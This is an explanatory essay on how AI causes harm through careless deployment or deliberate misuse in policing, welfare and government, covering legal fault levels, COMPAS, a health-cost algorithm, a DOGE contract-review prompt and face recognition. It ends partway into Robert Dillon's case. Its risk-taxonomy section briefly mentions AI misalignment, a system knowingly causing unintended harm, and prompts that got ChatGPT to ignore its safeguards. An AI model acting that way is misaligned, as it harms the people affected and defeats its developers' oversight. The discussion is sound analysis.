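# Careless Deployment and Deliberate Misuse of AI: Two Paths to Harm

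## What distinguishes carelessness from deliberate misuse

Police forces, welfare offices and border agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which infer things about people from data, to help decide whom to question, pay or stop. Careless deployment of such a system causes harm that nobody intended, because someone failed to take reasonable care over the system's purpose, limits or output. In deliberate misuse, the user aims to harm the people targeted or accepts harming them as a means to another aim. Repressive use is deliberate misuse by a state to silence, track or punish people for their identity, beliefs or lawful dissent.

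A detective might run a blurred still from a shop's security camera through face recognition software, which compares it with stored photographs and returns a likely match. The detective then arrests the man in the photograph, who was across town at the time of the crime. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, found at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face recognition in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of reports about AI harm. By contrast, police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a data platform that singles out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation.

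Carelessness and deliberate misuse can both put an innocent person in a cell, so the outcome alone does not distinguish them. The detective wanted to catch the thief and gained nothing from arresting someone else, whereas the authorities in Xinjiang wanted control over the people they detained. A more accurate face search would have spared the wrongly arrested man, but a more accurate platform in Xinjiang would help the police reach more of the people they are after.

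### Roles and terms

The developer builds an AI system, the deployer puts it to use, and the affected person is whoever the deployer uses its output on. One organisation can hold two of these roles. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI both builds and runs ChatGPT, but an insurance company that offers its customers a chatbot based on an OpenAI model is the deployer. The affected person may never touch the software or even know that someone used it, like the man across town whose face was searched for.

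Many systems that sort people score each person on how well they match what the system is meant to find. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the right people but also more false positives, people the system flags by mistake.

The probability that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the people checked who are actually among those the system is meant to find. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are on a wanted list, and the software recognises nine in ten of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag nine wanted people and about 100 others, so an officer who acts on a flag will stop the wrong person about eleven times out of twelve. If 10,000 of the 100,000 were on the list, the same software would flag 9,000 of them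 and 90 others, and 99% of its flags would be correct. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

A score can also measure the wrong thing. Developers often cannot observe what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Arrests are a common proxy for crimes committed. But police who patrol one district more heavily will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, so a system that learns from arrests will partly learn where police patrol.

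A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to generate more of it. The text that a user gives the model to respond to is called a prompt. The developer of a single-purpose tool mostly decides in advance what question it will answer, but whoever writes the prompt chooses the question for a language model, so an official can easily ask something that nobody tested the model on.

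### The legal scale of fault

Criminal lawyers have long needed finer distinctions than "on purpose" and "by accident". The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, lists four mental states in section 2.02, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to OpenCasebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching text, the aim was to get legislatures to drop words with no fixed meaning, such as "wickedly".

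One invented police chief, with one face search tool, is enough to illustrate all four.

- **Purpose.** A person acts purposely when causing the result is their "conscious object". The chief runs photographs of a lawful demonstration through the tool so that officers can arrest people for having attended.
- **Knowledge.** A person acts knowingly when aware that the result is "practically certain", whether or not they want it. The chief is after shoplifters only, but has seen figures showing that officers arrest several innocent people every month at the current threshold, and leaves it where it is.
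- **Recklessness.** A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The chief has read the developer's warning that a match is only a lead, and lets officers arrest on a match alone because it saves time.
- **Negligence.** A person acts negligently when they should be aware of such a risk and are not. The chief never opened the warning and never asked how often the tool is wrong.

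Under the Code, ordinary sloppiness is not enough for recklessness or negligence. The disregard of a risk, or the failure to notice it, must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same position. Where a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, not just negligence, which is one reason careless harm so often leaves nobody to prosecute. The Code also treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. A chief who strongly suspects that the tool failed its tests, and avoids asking, may therefore count as knowing that it did.

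Purpose belongs with deliberate misuse, and negligence with careless deployment. Recklessness is much worse than negligence, but it is still carelessness because the reckless chief does not want innocent people arrested. Knowledge is harder to classify. A chief who tolerates wrongful arrests as a by-product of catching shoplifters has not sought them. But if the chief accepts them because they frighten a neighbourhood into obedience, he or she is using them as a means, which is deliberate misuse even if the official purpose is still to catch shoplifters.

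People use the word "accident" for both blameless and careless harm, which makes the lowest levels of this scale hard to tell apart. Suppose a fifth version of the chief tested the tool, set a high threshold and required independent evidence before any arrest, but a witness and the software both picked out the same wrong man. Most people would call that arrest an accident, and nobody is to blame for it. Many would also call the arrest under the chief who never opened the warning an accident.

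### How AI risk researchers divide the ground

By 2019, people who wrote about the dangers of AI mostly sorted them into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe and criticize this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. In their account, misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious motives. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings. Separating the two helps policymakers choose a remedy. They can try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. To prevent accidents, they need more careful or more competent engineers, and systems that people can inspect and that do not fail catastrophically in new conditions.

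Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the accident and misuse views both consider only the last link in the causal chain. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. A better engineer might have helped, but someone else under the same pressure might well have done the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives around a decision. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became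 so steep than what set the avalanche off.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, though it is easily mistaken for a third category alongside carelessness and misuse. On this reading, the Uber crash can be partly an accident and also have structural causes. That seems right, and it applies to public agencies too. A welfare office under orders to cut costs also faces structural pressures that make harm more likely.

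Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and was among the authors of its safety plan, which has four areas of risk. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define them as follows:

- misuse, where a user intentionally has the system cause harm against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
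- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems, and which a change to any one of them would not have prevented.

They group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and the measures that stop a bad human actor differ a good deal from those that stop a bad AI. A developer can counter misuse by restricting access and monitoring users. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, can prevent much of the harm. They add that the areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

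The two opening cases fit this scheme badly. The false face match is a mistake by the software, but the definition does not cover the detective who failed to check it. The Xinjiang platform fits even less well. If the developer built it for the police to use in this way, nobody is acting against the developer's intent, so it is not misuse in DeepMind's sense. Shah and colleagues list surveillance and entrenched dictatorship among the structural risks they leave out of scope, which is odd because governments do these things on purpose. However, they were writing a developer's plan for preventing harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity, so their scheme should not be expected to classify police work.

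Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 recorded cases in the AI Incident Database. She identified six mechanisms of harm and checked them against a new random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | Who means harm | An example she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and generally the user too | Apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent |
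| AI misuse | The user only | Forum users who cloned celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker | Prompts that got ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards |
| AI failures | Nobody | Face recognition errors that led to wrongful arrests |
| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | Drivers who stopped watching a partly automated car |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Scheduling software that left Starbucks staff with erratic hours |

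Intent matters in this scheme because a remedy has to target the developer in cases of harm by design and the user in cases of misuse. Hoffmann also observes that a motivated culprit is a well-defined target, whereas unintentional harm usually has several causes and needs several parties to fix it.

Her scheme is the most useful of the three for classifying the cases of the detective and the platform. She separates a system's error from a person's failure to catch it, often through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A wrongful arrest can involve both. Integration harm covers another kind of carelessness, in which software works as its developer intended but in a setting where it should not have been used. The Xinjiang platform clearly falls under harm by design, or under misuse if the police used someone else's general-purpose product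 to cause the harm.

### The quarrel over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asks people to stop drawing the distinction without caveats. He is writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity, but his argument applies equally to smaller harms, such as those from police use of AI. He expects companies to deploy AI irresponsibly unless regulation stops them, as he thinks they do with any technology whose harms fall on others. Calling the result an accident excuses them. "They should have known better," he writes. "Some of them almost certainly did." Calling it misuse is also wrong, because that suggests they intended harm, when most were only willing to risk other people's lives for a large private benefit. Neither word covers the most common case, in which nobody took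 a foreseeable danger seriously enough.

Rohin Shah, later the lead author on the DeepMind plan, replied that people readily assign blame for accidents involving products. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him like the word that excuses everybody, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes it seem as if developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less so.

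Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against another suggestion from the same discussion, to replace "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". He argued that a researcher who hears of "recklessness risk" will think of an ordinary day at work, recall no reckless feelings and conclude that the warning is for someone else. The term also draws attention to the psychology of developers and away from the properties of the AI. Bensinger preferred "accident" because it is vaguer, and thought its real defect was that it sounds minor. He also argued that it is perfectly natural to distinguish bad outcomes that developers intended from those they did not.

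Each side of the disagreement over the word "accident" is probably right about some listeners. Another participant, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that road safety specialists are giving up the word. His understanding was that they are doing so because it suggests nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes answered that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident used "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

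Krueger's narrower claim that two categories are too few, which he later said was his main one, still stands. Byrnes, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, accepted it for existential risk. The legal scale works better here, and a commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* proposed something close to it: intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and, at the bottom, accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The legal scale also answers Bensinger's first worry, because negligence in law means failing to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed, so people can be negligent without feeling reckless. His second worry is stronger, because arguments about what a police chief knew can go on for years while the tool stays in use with the same error rate.

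### Counting incidents by intent

Hoffmann concedes much of this. She writes that intent is a spectrum and that many incidents fall in the middle, where developers or deployers neglected to consider a system's effects or recklessly disregarded harm that was easy to foresee. The line between harm by design and integration harm is especially hard to draw with confidence, because outsiders generally cannot see how an organisation reached its decisions. In such cases she treats the harm as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That rule is sensible for deciding whom to accuse, but when it is used to count incidents it biases the totals towards carelessness, most of all for the organisations that disclose least.

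Most incidents in her random sample of 200 came from unintentional mechanisms. AI failures contributed to 89, more than any other mechanism. Another 48 involved intentional harm that she could not classify as harm by design or misuse, because outsiders could not tell whether the culprit had built a harmful system or abused an ordinary one. Those 48 alone are about a quarter of the sample, not counting the confirmed cases of either kind. An incident can count under several mechanisms, so the figures do not add up to 200.

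A much larger collection gives a different picture. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It used language models to label each incident, with a human check on a sample of 100. The labels put 3,828 incidents, or 43%, under "malicious actors and misuse", which covers fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. The difference from Hoffmann's sample may reflect how the incidents were collected and classified more than how often misuse occurs. The two studies use different categories, and about two thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from a source that Hoffmann's sample did not include, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that groups news stories into incidents.

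Allmendinger and colleagues also labelled each incident by whether the harm came from the use that the system's provider intended or from misuse. They report no totals for that label, and totals would not separate carelessness from deliberate misuse, because their rules count a system that does harm while serving its evident purpose as "within purpose", whatever the purpose is. A platform built to track a minority would get the same label as the face search tool that picked the wrong man.

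Neither count is a good measure of how common repressive use is, and both probably understate it, because the databases depend on journalism. Hoffmann warns that they favour attention-grabbing incidents and topics of current debate. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and probably miss harm to less visible groups. Press reports will also be scarce where a security service works in secret and reporters who ask about it risk prison.

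Matching incidents to company records further limits which ones can be studied. *Whose Risks Count?* mainly compares incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no company that files with the SEC, and only 1,901 had the filings needed for the comparison. Among those 1,901, the share for malicious actors and misuse drops from 43% to 8%, largely because the records of 1,706 incidents in that category name no provider or deployer. Police ministries do not file with the SEC, and neither do private or state-owned suppliers that have no securities registered in the United States.

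The published categories put mass surveillance under the same code as propaganda and political deepfakes, so readers cannot get a separate figure for surveillance. Allmendinger and colleagues also count one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident, so a surveillance programme that runs for years and flags thousands of people can enter the data as a single case, with the same weight as one fraudulent phone call in a cloned voice.

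## How the wrong question produces harm

A careless deployment often goes wrong before anyone runs the software, when somebody decides what it should predict or judge. Its output may then be accurate and still mislead the people who rely on it, because they needed the answer to a different question.

### From a concern to a question

Researchers call this stage problem formulation, which means turning a vague concern into something a system can calculate from the available data. Suppose county officials worry that people released before trial will hurt someone. Turning that worry into a number for a judge takes five steps, and people can be careless at any of them.

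1. County officials set a goal. "Public safety" might mean less violence, less crime of any kind or fewer missed court dates, and the same defendant can be a bad risk for one and a good risk for another. If the officials do not choose, they get whatever goal the developer had in mind.
2. The developer picks a quantity to stand for the goal. Nobody has a record of every assault, so the developer will probably use arrests or convictions, which also depend on how police and prosecutors work.
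3. The developer collects data, which may come from another place or an earlier decade, or lack the necessary detail. A welfare agency that knows only what people earned in a year, for example, might assume that they earned it evenly, which is wrong for most casual workers.
4. Somebody specifies exactly what the system should answer. For a predictive model this is the target variable, the entry in past records that the model learns to predict. For a language model it is the wording of the prompt. "Any new arrest within two years" is precise, but it counts a shoplifter and a murderer alike.
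5. The system gives its output as a score, a label or a sentence. A judge who reads "high risk" may well picture violence, even if the target was any arrest at all.

Choosing a different quantity to predict can change the answer a great deal. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections measures recidivism, or return to crime, in three ways in its *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). Of the people released from its prisons in fiscal year 2022, police rearrested 43.7% within two years, courts reconvicted 28.3%, and 27.3% went back to prison. An official who asks a developer to predict "recidivism" could mean any of the three.

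### A perfect answer to the wrong question

Suppose 1,000 people leave jail in each of two districts, Northside and Southside, and 200 in each commit one new offence. Police detect 30% of offences in Northside and 60% in Southside, where they have more patrols. They therefore rearrest 60 people (6%) in Northside and 120 (12%) in Southside. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate the Southside group twice as dangerous, although 20% of each group reoffended.

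The model already predicts re-arrest without error, so more data of the same kind or a better model would not help. It would also get a perfect score on the usual test, which compares predictions with later arrests. Finding the fault would require a measure that does not depend on the police, such as a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime.

The error can also grow. If the police chief responds to the scores by moving even more patrols to Southside, and detection there rises to 80%, the re-arrest rate will go up to 16%. The next model will then rate people from Southside as nearly three times as dangerous as people from Northside, even though neither group's behavior has changed.

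### COMPAS and the fairness dispute

Much of the research on whether algorithms can be fair grew out of a 2016 argument over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk scores from the US company Northpointe. In *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers for interested agencies, Northpointe explained that its general recidivism score was designed to predict any arrest, for a misdemeanour or a felony, within two years. It described the product as a way to support decisions about treatment, programmes and case management.

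The score is a rank from 1 to 10, not a probability. A 10 means that a person's raw score falls in the top tenth of a comparison group, which the agency chooses from several, such as men in jail or men on probation. The same person could therefore get a different score in a different county.

Judges used the scores in sentencing. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge was sentencing Paul Zilly for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and the lawyers had then agreed on a plea deal. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, and according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the judge called the assessment "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would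 probably have given without COMPAS. Northpointe did not keep its product out of the courts, however. It had developed the score partly on people awaiting sentence, and its 2012 answers mention decisions about pretrial release.

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, also tested the scores and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained the scores of people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial cases and matched them to court records by name and birth date. Following Northpointe's benchmark, they counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. They treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table gives their results for Black and white defendants, with re-arrest rates calculated from their published counts.

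| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk score among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low score among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants, although the COMPAS questionnaire did not ask about race. Northpointe rejected the analysis because, as the bottom row shows, a higher-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were also equally calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of re-arrest whatever their race.

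Both sides could be right because the base rates differ, and the share of higher-risk scores that are correct depends on the base rate as well as the error rates. Suppose Northpointe had adjusted COMPAS so that Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants. Police would then have rearrested about 70% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk score, but still only 59% of the white ones. A judge who knew this would have had a reason to take the same score more seriously for a Black defendant.

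Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict is general. They considered three conditions for scores that are probabilities. The scores should be calibrated in each group, people who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and people who will not reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

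A little algebra shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who will reoffend, and x the average score of those who will not. The average over the whole group is by + (1 − b)x, and calibration requires this to equal b. Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b). If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that scores can come close to meeting all the conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates.

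A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, and a judge who has to interpret a score needs calibration. Statistics cannot settle whose need should come first. But both sides treated re-arrest as if it were the same as reoffending. If police detect a larger share of the offences that Black people commit, policing accounts for some of the gap between 51% and 39%, as it does for the whole gap between Northside and Southside. A score could then pass either side's test and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. The percentages also need some caution, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the datasets ProPublica built for its two-year comparison.

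In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited his COMPAS score before sentencing him to eight and a half years. MPR News reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) that judges could still consider the scores but not use them to decide how severe a sentence should be.

Every US state uses some form of risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to *United States of America* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The survey lists COMPAS as a common sentencing tool, widely used in states including California, Wisconsin and Florida. Judges make the final decision, but defendants often cannot examine how their scores were produced. Staff at the Wisconsin Department of Corrections completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the 2025 fiscal year. They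 use the results to decide how closely to supervise people, which programmes to offer them and how to respond when they break the rules. These uses are much closer to what Northpointe said the product was for.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Researchers can rarely compare a proxy with the thing it stands for, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the records to do so in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial system that US hospitals and insurers used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The developer had left race out of the inputs and trained the system to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

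The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

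Anyone who checked the system against spending would have found little wrong with it. At the median score, a Black patient's care cost $5,147 in the following year and a white patient's $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including practical barriers to seeing a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

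Researchers measured the effect by simulating a change in which sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients above it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total spending, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The chronic illness model was only a little worse at identifying expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total spending.

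When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with spending cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The new target is still a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records, so people who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are. It would also be hard to call the developer negligent under the Model Penal Code, which requires a gross deviation from reasonable behaviour. Spending was the usual target across the industry, the programme aimed partly to save money, and the system did well on standard measures of accuracy. A whole industry can evidently make the same poor choice while each company follows normal practice.

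### When the question is a prompt

An official with a language model can just type a question, without collecting records and choosing a target as the developer of a predictive model must. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. DOGE assigned him to work on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia had no background in health care or government, and he finished the first version of his script on his second day.

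ProPublica reported in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) that DOGE's script labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reviewed it with outside specialists in *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts Related to Veterans’ Health* (2025). The script gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and asked it to extract details such as the total value. It then gave the model the same text again and asked whether the contract was munchable.

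Lavingia's main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. He explained in some detail what that meant, but left much to the model's judgement, including which medical equipment was "critical". He did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant "necessary". The model had to judge whether prices were reasonable without any information about normal prices. He also told it to target diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) without saying what counted as DEI. DOGE staff also put that term to a language model when judging humanities grants.

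The results were often absurd. The model marked internet services for VA offices as munchable because they were "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. Another contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model could not find any of the details that the script required, so it treated the work as administrative and marked that contract as munchable too. It flagged more than 500 contracts on the ground that VA staff could easily do the work, during a department hiring freeze.

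The script also listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Using a language model to find these values was unnecessary, because the correct figures were in USASpending, a public database.

Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes were made" and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. He said VA staff had later corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he added. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review of contracts a "commonsense precedent" and said agency experts and senior staff checked each decision several times.

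ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The script may not have caused these cancellations, since the VA was cutting contracts anyway and did not explain individual decisions. ProPublica later quoted Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who doubted that anyone had done the work needed to show that the cancelled contracts were wasteful.

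How much blame people deserve for using the script depends largely on that review. Lavingia knew his list contained errors and passed it on believing that others would vet it. If they vetted it thoroughly, the script sorted contracts poorly but did little damage. If he or his superiors knew the vetting would be hasty, using the script was reckless. Earlier in the year, before he arrived, DOGE had sometimes given VA staff only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters.

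### What to settle before running anything

Reasonable care starts with defining the terms. A practical way to test a definition is to have two people who know the work use it to sort the same 50 cases separately, then see where they disagree. Two hospital managers would probably have disagreed about whether an internet connection counts as direct patient care, and somebody at the VA could then have decided. Without that decision, the model has to interpret the term, perhaps differently from one contract to the next.

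The deployer should also be able to explain why the proxy should track the goal, and for whom it might not. This requires a second measure with different weaknesses. Obermeyer and colleagues compared spending with laboratory results, and a county could compare arrests with a survey of crime victims. Testing against past records of the proxy itself would not help, since the Southside scores would pass that test perfectly.

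Finally, someone should test the system on cases whose answers are already known, including both cases it should flag and cases it should leave alone. ProPublica noticed that every past error addressed in the VA prompt was a failure to flag enough contracts. A small trial can also be falsely reassuring. If the model wrongly flags none of 100 essential contracts, the true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 1,500 mistakes among 50,000 such contracts.

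A small check would very likely have caught the $34 million error. Lavingia put the total number of VA contracts at 90,000. If the script had processed all of them, about one in 80 would have had that wrong value, and a random sample of 250 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Looking up 250 contracts in USASpending, at two minutes each, takes about one working day.

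## How outputs are misread by police and officials

Software can answer a reasonable question correctly and still do harm when the person reading the result takes it to mean more than it does. A police face search finds the stored photographs that look most like a picture of a suspect. The detective wants to know who committed the crime, and people easily mistake a result that reads "93% match" for an answer to that question.

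### From a camera still to an arrest warrant

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing police over his arrest in 2024, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his case explains how a face search works. With the legal steps added, the process goes roughly like this:

1. An officer obtains a picture of the unknown person, known as the probe image. It often comes from a surveillance camera, so the face may be small, badly lit or turned to one side.
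2. The software finds the face and converts its features into a template, which is a set of numbers. Some systems, or their operators, resize or enhance the picture first.
3. The software compares this template with the templates of the photographs in a gallery, such as a collection of mugshots and driving licence pictures. Each comparison gives a similarity score. Some products show it as a percentage, others as a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000.
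4. The software lists the candidates with the highest scores. Depending on the settings, there may be a handful or several hundred.
5. An officer or analyst looks through the list and picks someone to investigate, or decides that none of the faces is right.
6. Investigators look for other evidence. When they think they have enough, one of them swears a written statement, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime. If it does, the judge signs an arrest warrant.

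The similarity score measures how close two templates are on a scale specific to the product. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person, and an officer cannot convert the score into a probability without knowing how often strangers score that high.

A face recognition search with no minimum score always returns someone, even if the suspect is not in the gallery, because some photograph will always be the closest match. With a minimum score, a search can return no one, but in a very large gallery many strangers may still score above it. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs a system for police across Florida that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one in a million comparisons between different people scored above the minimum, a search of that gallery would return about 38 wrong candidates, all of whom would look something like the suspect.

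### The chance that the top candidate is the culprit

The top candidate on the list is the culprit only if the culprit is in the gallery and the software ranks that person first. The chance of this is g × r, where g is the chance that the culprit is in the gallery and r is the chance that the software ranks a culprit who is there first.

Suppose r, the chance that the software ranks the culprit first when the culprit is in the gallery, is 90%. If g, the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, is 50%, the top candidate is guilty with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If g is 10%, the probability falls to 9%, even though the software is equally good. A developer can measure r by searching for people known to be in a gallery, but g depends on the crime. It might be high for a burglary in a town where police have photographed most of the active burglars, and low for a fraud by somebody passing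 through from another state. A poor picture lowers r. If r is only 50% and g is 50%, the probability that the top candidate is guilty is 25%.

A candidate with a 45% chance of being guilty is a very good lead, since the police may have had no name before the search, but that person is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

Other evidence can settle the matter. Suppose investigators find that the candidate's phone was near the bank at the time of the crime, as they would for 60% of guilty people and 3% of innocent ones. This evidence is 20 times as likely if the candidate is guilty. Odds are the easiest way to combine it with the search result. A probability of 45% is odds of 45 to 55, or about 0.82. Multiplying by 20 gives 16.4, which is a probability of about 94%. For a candidate who started at 9%, the same evidence raises the probability to only 66%, so about a third of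 such candidates would still be innocent.

This multiplication works only if the new evidence is independent of the search, meaning that whatever led the software to the wrong person does not also make the new evidence point to them. A phone location record meets this condition, because a person's resemblance to a bank robber does not affect where their phone was during the robbery.

### Why a photo line-up can repeat the mistake

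Police often follow a face search by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among several others, called fillers. If the witness picks the candidate, that is not a separate identification, though it looks like one, because the software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit and the witness is also looking for a resemblance. The fillers make this worse because, as the ACLU complaint explains, police choose them to resemble the candidate, so an innocent candidate will usually look more like the real culprit than any of the fillers do.

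Suppose a witness would pick the culprit from six photographs 80% of the time. If police traced an innocent man through a number plate, he would probably look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness would pick him about one time in six. A pick would then be 4.8 times as likely if the suspect were guilty, and would raise the probability of his guilt from 45% to 80%. But if police found an innocent look-alike through a face search, the witness might pick him 60% of the time. A pick would then be only 1.3 times as likely if the suspect were guilty, and would raise the probability from 45% to just 52%.

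| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | Chance that the top candidate is guilty | After a witness picks the candidate from a line-up | After independent evidence that is 20 times likelier if the candidate is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 85% | 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 52% | 94% |
| 10% | 9% | 12% | 66% |

The 80% and 60% figures are invented, and the true ones will vary with the witness and the photographs. However, in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up after a false match. In others, an officer compared the pictures and agreed with the software, but that comparison has the same weakness.

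### Robert Dillon's arrest

Dillon's case shows how much contrary evidence an investigator can collect without changing course. Most of the details are allegations from his complaint.

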